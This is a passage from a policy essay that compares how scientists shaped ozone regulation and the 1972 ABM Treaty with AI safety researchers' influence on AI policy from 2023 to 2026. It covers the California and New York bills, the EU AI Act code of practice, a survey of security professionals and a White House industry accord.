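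To avoid such fights, Stix and Maas recommend what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. A researcher who worries about surveillance today and another who fears a permanent dictatorship could both back limits on AI systems that monitor and manipulate citizens, without accepting each other's view of the future. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements on military AI, disinformation and the publication of research that criminals could misuse.

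Stix and Maas warn that an agreement between people with different reasons for it may collapse when AI changes and those reasons start to support different policies. People may also settle on a measure too early and miss a better one that further argument would have revealed. Or they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements on specific measures, such as a certificate that requires named safety tests.

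Disagreement can also help experts, because an outsider learns more when opponents agree than when friends do. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that a technology is dangerous, and an expert would warn about it 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. One warning should raise the official's estimate to about 29 per cent. A warning from a second expert should raise it to about 62 per cent if that expert judged the evidence independently, but should leave it at 29 per cent if he or she merely repeated the first.

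The British ozone reports showed some of the value of rival experts. They were distrustful of American methods, but their models still predicted a substantial loss of ozone. But rival experts help only if officials can see where they agree, which is hard when newspapers draw opposite conclusions from the same report, as they did in 1976.

AI researchers have made at least one serious attempt to find points of agreement. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, published an essay with Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues, who expect it to transform the world very quickly. They agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that companies should be more open about their systems, and that governments need to be able to follow what developers are doing. A minister has more reason to trust these points than if Kokotajlo's group had made them alone. They are mostly measures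 for finding out more, which both sides can support because each expects the evidence to favour it. The essay is much less useful to a minister who must decide whether companies may build more powerful systems in the meantime.

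## How ozone advice became national policy, and whether AI offers the same conditions

By 1986 American officials could no longer put off a decision about CFCs, because a lawsuit had given the EPA a deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued in 1984, arguing that the agency was neglecting its duty under the Clean Air Act. The settlement required the EPA to say by May 1987 whether it would propose new rules, and to make a final decision by November. Scientists did not have to persuade the Reagan administration to take up the subject, because Congress had imposed that duty on the EPA in 1977, before Reagan took office.

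The deadline also changed American companies' incentives. If the EPA was likely to restrict CFCs at home, they had good reason to want the same limits on their European competitors. Benedick told the Senate that the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal talks began. The Alliance had in mind a limit on growth rather than deep cuts.

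### The American position and the fight over it

The United States had not always wanted a strict treaty. In 1982, members of its delegation said they would not have banned aerosol sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then, according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). A year later, the government asked other countries to copy the ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing because they had already given up the sprays. The European Community instead offered a cap on production capacity. Its companies had spare capacity, so they could accept the cap without cutting production.

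In November 1986 the State Department proposed much more demanding terms, with an early freeze, then gradual cuts until only uses without a substitute remained, and regular reviews of the treaty in the light of new science. American negotiators spoke of a 95 per cent reduction, which would affect their own companies as well as Europe's. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the case, thinks the most important reason for the eventual 50 per cent cut was that activist US officials took an extreme position and held it for months. This supports Haas, because he counts some of those officials as members of the ozone network. But the network did not get what it asked for, since the final figure was a compromise with the Europeans, who wanted only a freeze.

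Opposition grew inside the administration in the first half of 1987. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal regulations for the president, doubted that strict controls were worth the cost. Other officials would accept a freeze but no cuts. Some opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses, and Benedick recalls that Congress and the press ridiculed the suggestion. American industry, which the sceptics might have expected to support them, stayed out of the campaign against the treaty.

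The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution asking Reagan to keep to the original position. Senators had also introduced bills on ozone protection. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* records that one of them, John Chafee, asked Benedick in May 1987 whether his bills had helped the negotiations, and Benedick said yes. Even a foreign government that dismissed American diplomats had to consider what Congress might do on its own.

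A study by the Council of Economic Advisers, which reports to the president, then made the sceptics' case much harder to defend. It found that preventing future skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, using either the EPA's or industry's estimate of the cost. Benedick called the study a major break. Reagan personally confirmed the strong American position, and Benedick kept his job.

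The Council's economists did not belong to the ozone network and had no obvious wish to expand the EPA's powers, so an official who distrusted environmental regulators had more reason to believe them. But they had to take the forecasts of ozone loss from the scientists, so they could not independently check the atmospheric science. James Hammitt, an economist who worked on CFC policy, thought that even a rough comparison without numbers would have justified controls, given the risk of a global catastrophe. If he was right, the study mattered mainly because it took away an argument that opponents had expected to win.

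### What the United States gained by acting alone

The EPA's estimates show the American interest more fully. The economist Scott Barrett tabulated them, and Sunstein reproduces the figures, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
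| The US alone applies the Protocol's cuts | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The benefits came mostly from better health. The EPA expected that, without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million Americans to die of skin cancer by 2165 and more than 25 million to develop cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce these figures to about 200,000 deaths and two million cases of cataracts.

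The middle row shows that the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if every other country had refused to act. American cuts would hardly have changed the ozone loss expected by 2100, because growing production elsewhere would have offset them. But they would have delayed the damage by decades, giving many Americans more protection from the sun during that time. Even if the benefits had been overestimated sixtyfold, they would still have covered the cost.

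An error that large is less far-fetched than it sounds. Most of the deaths were far in the future, so the result depended on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year of waiting. The present value of a benefit B that arrives in t years is:

present value = B / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today. At 6 per cent it is worth about 30 cents. The EPA chose a fairly low rate. Using a Canadian study from 1997, Sunstein also roughly estimates a worldwide net gain of about $900 billion between 1987 and 2060. That is only a quarter of what the EPA expected for the United States alone, though Sunstein's estimate covers a much shorter period. Such totals are a poor guide to the exact size of the gain, but no systematic analysis in the late 1980s found that the treaty would leave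 the United States worse off.

Reagan's advisers can't have seen this exact table in the spring of 1987, because it describes a treaty that governments had not yet agreed on. It is better evidence of how officials saw the American interest at the time than of what persuaded the president.

On these figures, the United States had no reason to cheat, so the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept it. The United States still wanted a treaty because other countries' participation would add $2.2 trillion to its gain. Poorer countries had less reason of their own to join. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem", and people with darker skin were less likely to get the cancers in question. Their governments accepted limits in return for a ten-year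 delay and, later, money. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

Sunstein takes this as evidence that states follow their perceived interests. He compares ozone with climate change, where scientists also organised international assessments, but American officials of both parties came to see the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 as a bad bargain. Britain, which had resisted CFC controls, was among the strongest supporters of climate controls. Evidently, a network of experts could have strong scientific support and still fail to change American policy.

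But the comparison doesn't refute Haas's argument. If officials had believed that CFCs were harmless, the $21 billion cost would have given them a reason to do nothing. They counted a $1,373 billion benefit from controls only because they accepted what chemists told them about chlorine and what doctors told them about ultraviolet light. The cost of following experts' advice seems to limit their influence, as the distribution of power does in Haas's account. Pielke objects to any account in which politicians only had to follow the scientists, and the quarrel of 1987 supports him. The experts supplied the reasons for controls, but they needed a lawsuit, a nearly unanimous Senate and a group of economists to win the argument.

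### DuPont's three weeks

DuPont said in 1986 that it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions. The company still denied that CFCs posed an immediate danger and described the limit as a precaution. According to Falkner, its statement ended the industry's united opposition to international controls.

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, reminding it that it had promised in the 1970s to do so if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Richard Heckert, the chairman, refused in early March, saying that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, the Senate then unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol, and the Ozone Trends Panel announced that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont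 said it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

Haas thinks the ozone network influenced DuPont, and the timing supports this. The company's technology and market share did not change in those three weeks of March, but the published evidence did. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, had worked on the panel's report, so the company's initial refusal is a little odd. Perhaps he kept the unpublished results confidential, or perhaps his managers didn't absorb them until newspapers reported them.

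Falkner puts more weight on what he calls technological power, the ability of companies to decide which alternatives exist and how soon. DuPont spent some $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. It revived the programme in 1986 and was spending more than $45 million a year on it by 1989. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales and were not especially profitable. A treaty that forced everyone to switch would create a market for new chemicals in which DuPont had a head start. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

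Haas's and Falkner's accounts are closer than they first appear. Falkner agrees that growing scientific evidence prompted DuPont's shift in 1986, and he attributes the idea of a commercial gamble partly to observers' suspicions at the time. Most of his chapter covers the years after 1987, when companies' choices of technology influenced how fast governments could tighten the treaty, while Haas's strongest claims are about the period before.

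DuPont's internal papers from March 1988 would help most in deciding between Haas's and Falkner's accounts. They would favour Haas if they showed that managers discussed the panel's findings and then asked what a phase-out would cost, and Falkner if they showed that managers had already approved a forecast of profits from substitutes and were waiting for a suitable moment to act on it. The papers might also show that the lawyers were worried about claims from people with skin cancer, which neither account emphasises.

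Other producers provide a second test, since they could all read the same scientific reports. Atochem, the French producer, opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, while ICI, its British counterpart, changed its position after it saw a market in substitutes. If evidence alone had decided the matter, they should have changed their minds at about the same time. The difference supports Falkner's account, although European governments also protected their companies from the American argument for longer.

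The history of the first substitutes also supports his view. Companies rushed to make more HCFC-22, a related gas that does less damage to ozone. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might soon prove unacceptable, but DuPont and several others expanded production anyway. ICI invested in HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and European governments other than France later argued for faster cuts in HCFCs. The producers all had the same warning and acted according to what they had to sell.

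The most plausible reading is that the scientists determined when DuPont gave up CFCs, and that DuPont's technology made the switch affordable. A company with no alternative to sell might have responded to the Trends Panel's report by asking for another review.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The American path to the Protocol depended on four conditions: the country that acted faced the harm itself, affordable substitutes were attainable, the product was a small part of its makers' business, and the country would gain even if it acted alone.

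AI meets the first of these at least partly. An engineered virus or a system that nobody could control would endanger the country that built the model as well as its rivals. In this respect AI is more like CFCs than like a factory that pollutes a river just before it crosses the border. But American officials could estimate how many deaths a given percentage of ozone loss would cause, and no such calculation exists for loss of control. Sunstein also thinks it mattered that people could easily picture skin cancer and associated it with pleasures such as sunbathing. Many people can picture a dangerous AI, but mainly from films, which may make a minister less likely to take the subject seriously.

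Finding substitutes is a much bigger problem for AI. People used CFCs to keep food cold and clean circuit boards, and AT&T, the American telephone company, found that a solvent made partly from citrus fruit could also clean the boards. Buyers of advanced AI want systems that can carry out long, difficult tasks without supervision, and that same ability worries AI safety researchers. A hospital could use a narrow system that only reads scans, but a narrow system would not work for a company that wants AI to run its software department.

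The lack of a substitute today need not prevent regulation of AI. In 1987 there was no good replacement for several uses of CFCs, and the treaty encouraged companies to look for one by assuring them of a market. Governments might do the same for AI by announcing a date after which they will allow only systems that meet a demanding safety standard. Chemists in 1987 at least had promising candidates, including HCFC-22, which was already on sale, but AI safety researchers don't yet know how to make a highly capable system reliably controllable. If they found an affordable way, they would have supplied the substitute themselves, whereas ozone scientists weren't responsible for developing replacements for CFCs.

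CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to advanced models. A rule that stopped them from building better models would threaten their survival. Google is more like DuPont because it earns most of its money from advertising and could survive without the best model. But its managers may see AI as the future of search, which would give Google more reason to fight regulation than DuPont had to defend CFCs, an old product with thin margins.

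The benefit of acting alone is also less certain for AI. Every tonne of CFCs that Americans did not release meant less chlorine in the stratosphere, whatever other countries did. The danger from AI does not accumulate like this. If one country stops and another builds an uncontrollable system a year later, the first country has gained a year, which could be valuable if researchers used it well. Stopping would achieve much more if no other country were close to building such a system, because none could quickly take its place.

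One similarity favours agreement: few companies produce at the frontier. Thirteen CFC producers founded the programmes that tested substitutes for safety, and only a handful had the money to lead the search for them. Only a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, can build the most capable AI models. Officials can meet all their leaders together, and one company that departs from the others' position can change the politics, as DuPont did. But an AI model, unlike a CFC plant, can be copied. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the number of companies able to build such a model no longer limits how many people can misuse it.

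### How a state's beliefs change its choice

A simple game shows why beliefs about AI matter. Two rival states each decide whether to race to develop advanced AI or hold back. The table gives one state's results in invented points.

| What happens | Points if leadership brings lasting advantage | Points if loss of control would harm the leader too |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| This state races alone | 8 | 4 |
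| This state holds back alone | 2 | −2 |
| Both race | 4 | −1 |

In the middle column, the government believes that whoever leads in AI will keep a lasting military and economic advantage. If the rival holds back, racing brings 8 points instead of 6. If the rival races, racing brings 4 instead of 2. The government therefore does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both get 4, although they would have had 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the United States did not face over ozone.

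The right-hand column keeps the advantage of leading but adds a possible catastrophe in which both states lose 20 points. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one state races and 25 per cent if both do. A state that races alone then expects 8 − (0.20 × 20) = 4 points, which is less than the 6 it gets when both hold back. It now prefers to hold back if it trusts the rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it still races, since racing gives it −1 and holding back gives it −2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which the two sides want the same outcome but need to be confident in each other.

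Other estimates of the danger lead to different policies. Suppose the government puts it at 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. Racing while the rival holds back is then worth 7 points, compared with 6 if both hold back. If the rival races, racing is worth 2 points and holding back 1, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. If the government instead keeps the 20 per cent estimate for one racing state but puts the danger above 30 per cent when both race, it should hold back even if the rival races. Its position is then much like that of the United States in 1987.

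So AI safety researchers could change what a state sees as its interest without changing its attitude to its rival. They would have to persuade it that leading does not protect it from loss of control, and that this danger outweighs the advantage of leading. Both governments would need to believe this, and each would need a way to know that the other did. Experts' estimates in surveys differ so widely that they give a government little help in choosing between the two columns.

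The game doesn't allow a state to race towards some abilities and hold back on others, or to race first in the hope of using its lead to make AI safe. It also leaves out the separate interests of the companies in each state. Someone who thinks a country needs the lead before it can negotiate would also reject the game's single choice between racing and holding back.

### The strategists behind the 1972 treaty

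Military rivalry makes AI so unlike ozone that some writers look to nuclear arms control for a better precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, credits a community of American scientists and strategists with much of the thinking behind the treaty. Stix and Maas present this community as an example for experts on AI policy. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and likens the strategists to effective altruists.

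The strategists' main idea was that a defence could make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The remaining 100 are enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side dares to strike. If one side then built a defence that could stop 100 missiles, it would be nearly useless against a full attack of 1,000, but it could stop the 100 left after a first strike. The side with the defence might be tempted to attack, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first, so both would be safer if neither built the defence.

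There had never been a war between two nuclear powers, and nobody could run an experiment to see what one would be like, so leaders' expectations came from theories and models. AI safety researchers are in a similar position when they reason about systems far more capable than any that exist. The nuclear strategists had nothing like the Halley Bay ozone record, yet they persuaded many American officials, who had assumed that protecting cities was plainly in the national interest, that a mutual limit on protection would serve it better.

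Besides publishing the theory, Adler says, they drew up an agenda for negotiations, worked on bargaining positions, and proposed ways to verify an agreement, review it later and withdraw from it. Many became full partners of the politicians and military officers who made policy. They also passed their ideas to the Soviet Union. Stix and Maas add that the experts continued to agree closely on concrete policy goals and built links with Soviet scientists. Persuading Soviet leaders took time. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued against missile defences at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was unconvinced and thought that defending one's people was a moral duty.

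The influence of the ideas is open to doubt, as it is with ozone. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and American advantage all at once when it negotiated the treaty. Missile defence was also expensive and technically doubtful, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system, so Nixon was limiting a weapon that Congress might have stopped funding. The strategists had a good argument, but they also made it in unusually favourable circumstances.

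The most useful part of the precedent for AI is the way the strategists argued. They told each government that its rival's fear put its own country in danger, without asking it to trust or like the rival. AI safety researchers can make a similar argument about a rival's carelessness, since a system that escapes control in one country may harm both. Like the strategists, they can also prepare verification methods before politicians ask for them and talk to their counterparts on the other side.

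Verifying limits on AI would be much harder, though. An ABM system needed huge radars and launch sites that took years to build, and each side could watch for them by satellite. Satellites may find a large data centre, but they can't show what kind of model developers are training there or how carefully. Missile defences also had no commercial value, so although defence contractors lost orders, no company stood to lose customers if governments limited them. The strategists who favoured the treaty largely agreed on how a nuclear war might begin. AI safety researchers have several accounts of how a catastrophe might happen, and these lead to different treaties.

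The ABM Treaty did not end the arms race. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides went on adding warheads to their missiles. James Cameron, a historian of the negotiations, writes that the 1972 agreements fitted the ideas of Thomas Schelling, a leading strategist, and that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks". The United States left the treaty in 2002. A comparable agreement on AI might ban one especially dangerous practice, such as letting AI systems decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, while both countries kept competing over everything else. That would be worth having, but it would do little to reassure someone whose main fear is that companies will build systems they can't control.

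## Influence, capture or division in AI policy from 2023 to 2026

In 2020 Belfield thought AI researchers were well placed to keep influencing governments and companies. In his view, all five of Cross's conditions for expert influence favoured them at the time, but he could not tell whether the researchers would stay united.

| Cross's condition | What Belfield expected | Situation in December 2026 |
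|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | It would stay uncertain, though the sense of crisis might fade | Still uncertain, and far more salient |
| Experts have access to decision-makers | High-level access would continue | Good, but best for company executives |
| Respected data exist, and the experts' aims fit those of existing institutions | Data would improve | More data, but slowing down conflicts with the American aim of leading |
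| Experts act early or while the matter is technical | The opportunity would shrink but not vanish | AI has become an election issue |
| Experts are credible and more united than their competitors | Unclear | Divided, but so is the industry |

The sense of crisis persisted because more capable systems kept causing new alarms, including the Hugging Face intrusion. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress that November. Belfield was right that the subject might become tied to wider political beliefs, which makes it harder for experts to settle questions quietly with officials.

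Cross's last condition compares experts with their competitors, so disagreements among AI safety researchers matter less if AI companies also disagree. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. Early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Belfield's doubts about unity proved justified on military AI, one of his main subjects. He had counted Google's withdrawal from Project Maven as a success for its employees, but suspected that people who wanted to work with the armed forces might be more united. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

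### How to recognise each outcome

Cross's conditions help to predict whether experts will persuade a government. To judge whether they did, we can look for these signs:

- **Influence:** a government binds itself or its companies, against its earlier position, and relies on what the experts found.
- **Capture:** a measure matches what developers asked for, and the experts stop pressing for more.
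- **Division:** officials cite rival experts as a reason to wait.

The American position on ozone in 1987 is evidence of influence, because a government that had doubted its own ban on spray cans accepted deep cuts in CFCs based on scientists' forecasts. It is also partial evidence of capture, since American producers wanted limits on their European rivals. But the scientists kept pressing, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase CFCs out. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence of capture until we know what the experts did next.

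### Britain and the warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. Six days later the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, signed by scientists and the same three executives. Sunak had therefore heard the warning from the executives before the scientists made it together in public. Nobody can say how much each group contributed to his change of mind.

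AI safety researchers wanted limits on AI development as well as recognition of its dangers. Many had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause, and in October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and other scientists said governments should be ready to license the development of the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also told the US Senate that he favoured licences. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union declared that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Several developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement was not binding. In April 2024, Politico reported that several had still not given the British institute that access.

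In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak repeated the scientists' sentence about extinction, then added that "some experts think it will never happen at all" and that Britain would not rush to regulate. The experts had changed what his government believed, but their disagreement gave it a reason not to legislate. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but then repeatedly delayed the bill.

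In October 2023, President Biden issued an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which had previously relied on voluntary promises. This duty counts as influence by the first sign, but it lasted only fifteen months. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in February 2025 his vice president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

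Before that reversal, Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that the community had shown it could shape public debate, but that the letter asking for a pause had done nothing to slow development. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) was more hopeful about scientists who work across borders, but warned that politicians can co-opt or blame independent experts. Sunak was subtler, taking the experts' warning seriously but leaving out the part of their advice that would have cost companies most.

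### California's veto and the laws that followed

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton and Bengio supported it, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set such rules. Anthropic obtained several amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

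Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection had some merit, because a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. He also appointed a group to advise him on safeguards, and one of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill.

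Newsom acted despite this apparent division. In June 2025 Li's group recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which included all three measures. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December, after legislators agreed to weaken it.

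| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | No |
| Hire outside auditors | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

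Under SB 1047, the fine for a model trained with $100 million of computation could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The laws that passed also left out the duty to hold back a dangerous model, which mattered most to people who fear a catastrophe. The original RAISE Act had included that duty.

SB 53 partly fits the pattern of capture. Anthropic endorsed it, and its main requirement added little work for the leading developers, which already published safety plans. But those plans were voluntary, and the law now limits developers' freedom to abandon them. Legislators and campaigners also kept asking for more regulation.

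Two other California bills concerned independent checks. As introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. An early version gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. This would encourage them to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 addressed part of this problem by requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and giving the public a way to report misconduct. Illinois legislators also considered a bill on frontier developers, SB 315.

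Many technology companies would rather have one national AI standard than a different law in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, has argued for a national standard. Using the association's own assumptions, its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

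After the Senate refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by order. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

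Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination, so it is better evidence about AI ethics than about the fear of catastrophe. But a company challenged it in court, and the state weakened it without any new finding that the danger was smaller. Trump's threat did not stop every state, since Hochul signed the RAISE Act only days after his order. However, companies had less reason to fight her law once she had softened it.

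### Europe's binding duties

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, but set no duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and other groups wanted the act to cover those models. OpenAI lobbied against treating its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

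A month later the three governments accepted binding duties for developers of the most capable models, who must test the models, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. One passage explaining the law mentions problems with controlling systems that don't follow human intentions, an idea that came from AI safety research.

The Commission also asked independent experts to write a code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Bengio led one of the working groups. The code appeared in July 2025 and lists four severe risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Meta's refusal suggests that the code contained requirements that some developers did not want.

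This is the best case of influence so far. Governments reversed their earlier position, bound companies, and put the experts' account of the danger into an official text. But ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had alarmed many politicians, writers and artists who had never read a paper on loss of control, and their alarm made it easier for the European Parliament to insist on duties. The code also lets each developer set the most important number, the level of acceptable risk, as long as it explains its reasons.

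### How national security professionals see the danger

American presidents will probably take more advice on AI from national security officials than from computer scientists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the views of 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included current and former civilian officials, military officers and academics. Nearly half had worked in the Department of Defense, and a third in the president's executive office.

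| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Most likely date for artificial general intelligence | Median 2032 |
| Will AI operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it? | 33% expected this |
| Is there at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050? | 40% thought so |
| Is the risk of catastrophe at or above the level you find acceptable? | 61% of those who answered both questions |
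| Should there be a regulatory standard for AI in cybersecurity? | 93% favoured one |

Only 40 per cent put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 per cent or more, so the typical respondent probably put it below 5 per cent. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 10 per cent for a much worse outcome, extinction or similar disempowerment. The questions cover different events and periods, but these professionals seem less worried than AI researchers about the worst outcomes. Many still consider the risk unacceptable because they will accept very little risk of ten million deaths.

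Misuse by adversaries came first in their ranking of threats, with 72 per cent placing it among their top three. Officials who mainly fear what a rival will do with AI have a reason to build faster, rather than to slow down as they would if they feared loss of control. Of the same group, 54 per cent also expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely.

They also disagreed about how to regulate. For cybersecurity, 36 per cent preferred federal rules combined with industry-specific rules, 31 per cent preferred industry-specific rules alone, and 26 per cent wanted mandatory federal requirements for every industry. When asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system in cyberspace, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on how people had set up the system, and nobody was highly confident that operators could.

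This was not a random sample. The institute looked for people with relevant experience, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so officials who find the subject unimportant are probably missing. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the project. Even a random sample of 111 would leave a wide margin of error around the 33 per cent who expected AI to escape human control:

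1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 111) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percentage points either way

The survey closed just before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, so it may understate how worried these people were by the autumn.

The launch of the results shows how findings can become exaggerated before they reach politicians. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes one of the institute's directors as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Only a third of respondents had expected this. An official who later discovered the discrepancy might trust the institute's next warning less.

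### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Dario Amodei had been complaining for months that governments were too slow. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. On 12 September, according to the Indian news agency ANI, his "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, developers would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. It could hardly have taken the other two alone, but they might also have hurt it the most.

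The same month, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that take over the work of improving AI. The researchers included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid improvement in AI in which each generation of systems helps to build a better one. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, on some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

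Company and university scientists had also worked together on the Ozone Trends Panel, where DuPont's Mack McFarland sat with Rowland. A warning is more believable when some of its authors work for businesses that regulation might hurt. But AI companies can also gain from saying their products will soon be extraordinarily powerful, whereas DuPont gained nothing from the claim that CFCs destroyed ozone faster than people had thought. The AI paper also had no official standing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists it as a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and a Cambridge research programme, and no government had to respond to it.

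President Trump opposed new rules. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members of Congress had no consensus. Later that month, CBS News quoted Trump as saying that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said he was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

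That explanation fits none of the three signs. Trump did not cite rival experts, as Sunak had, and he wanted leadership before any company asked for it. He seems to have heard the warning but cared more about leadership. If so, greater agreement among AI safety researchers would not have been enough to persuade him.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the one-page accord, in which each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an independent outside auditor. A committee of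 independent directors reviews the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

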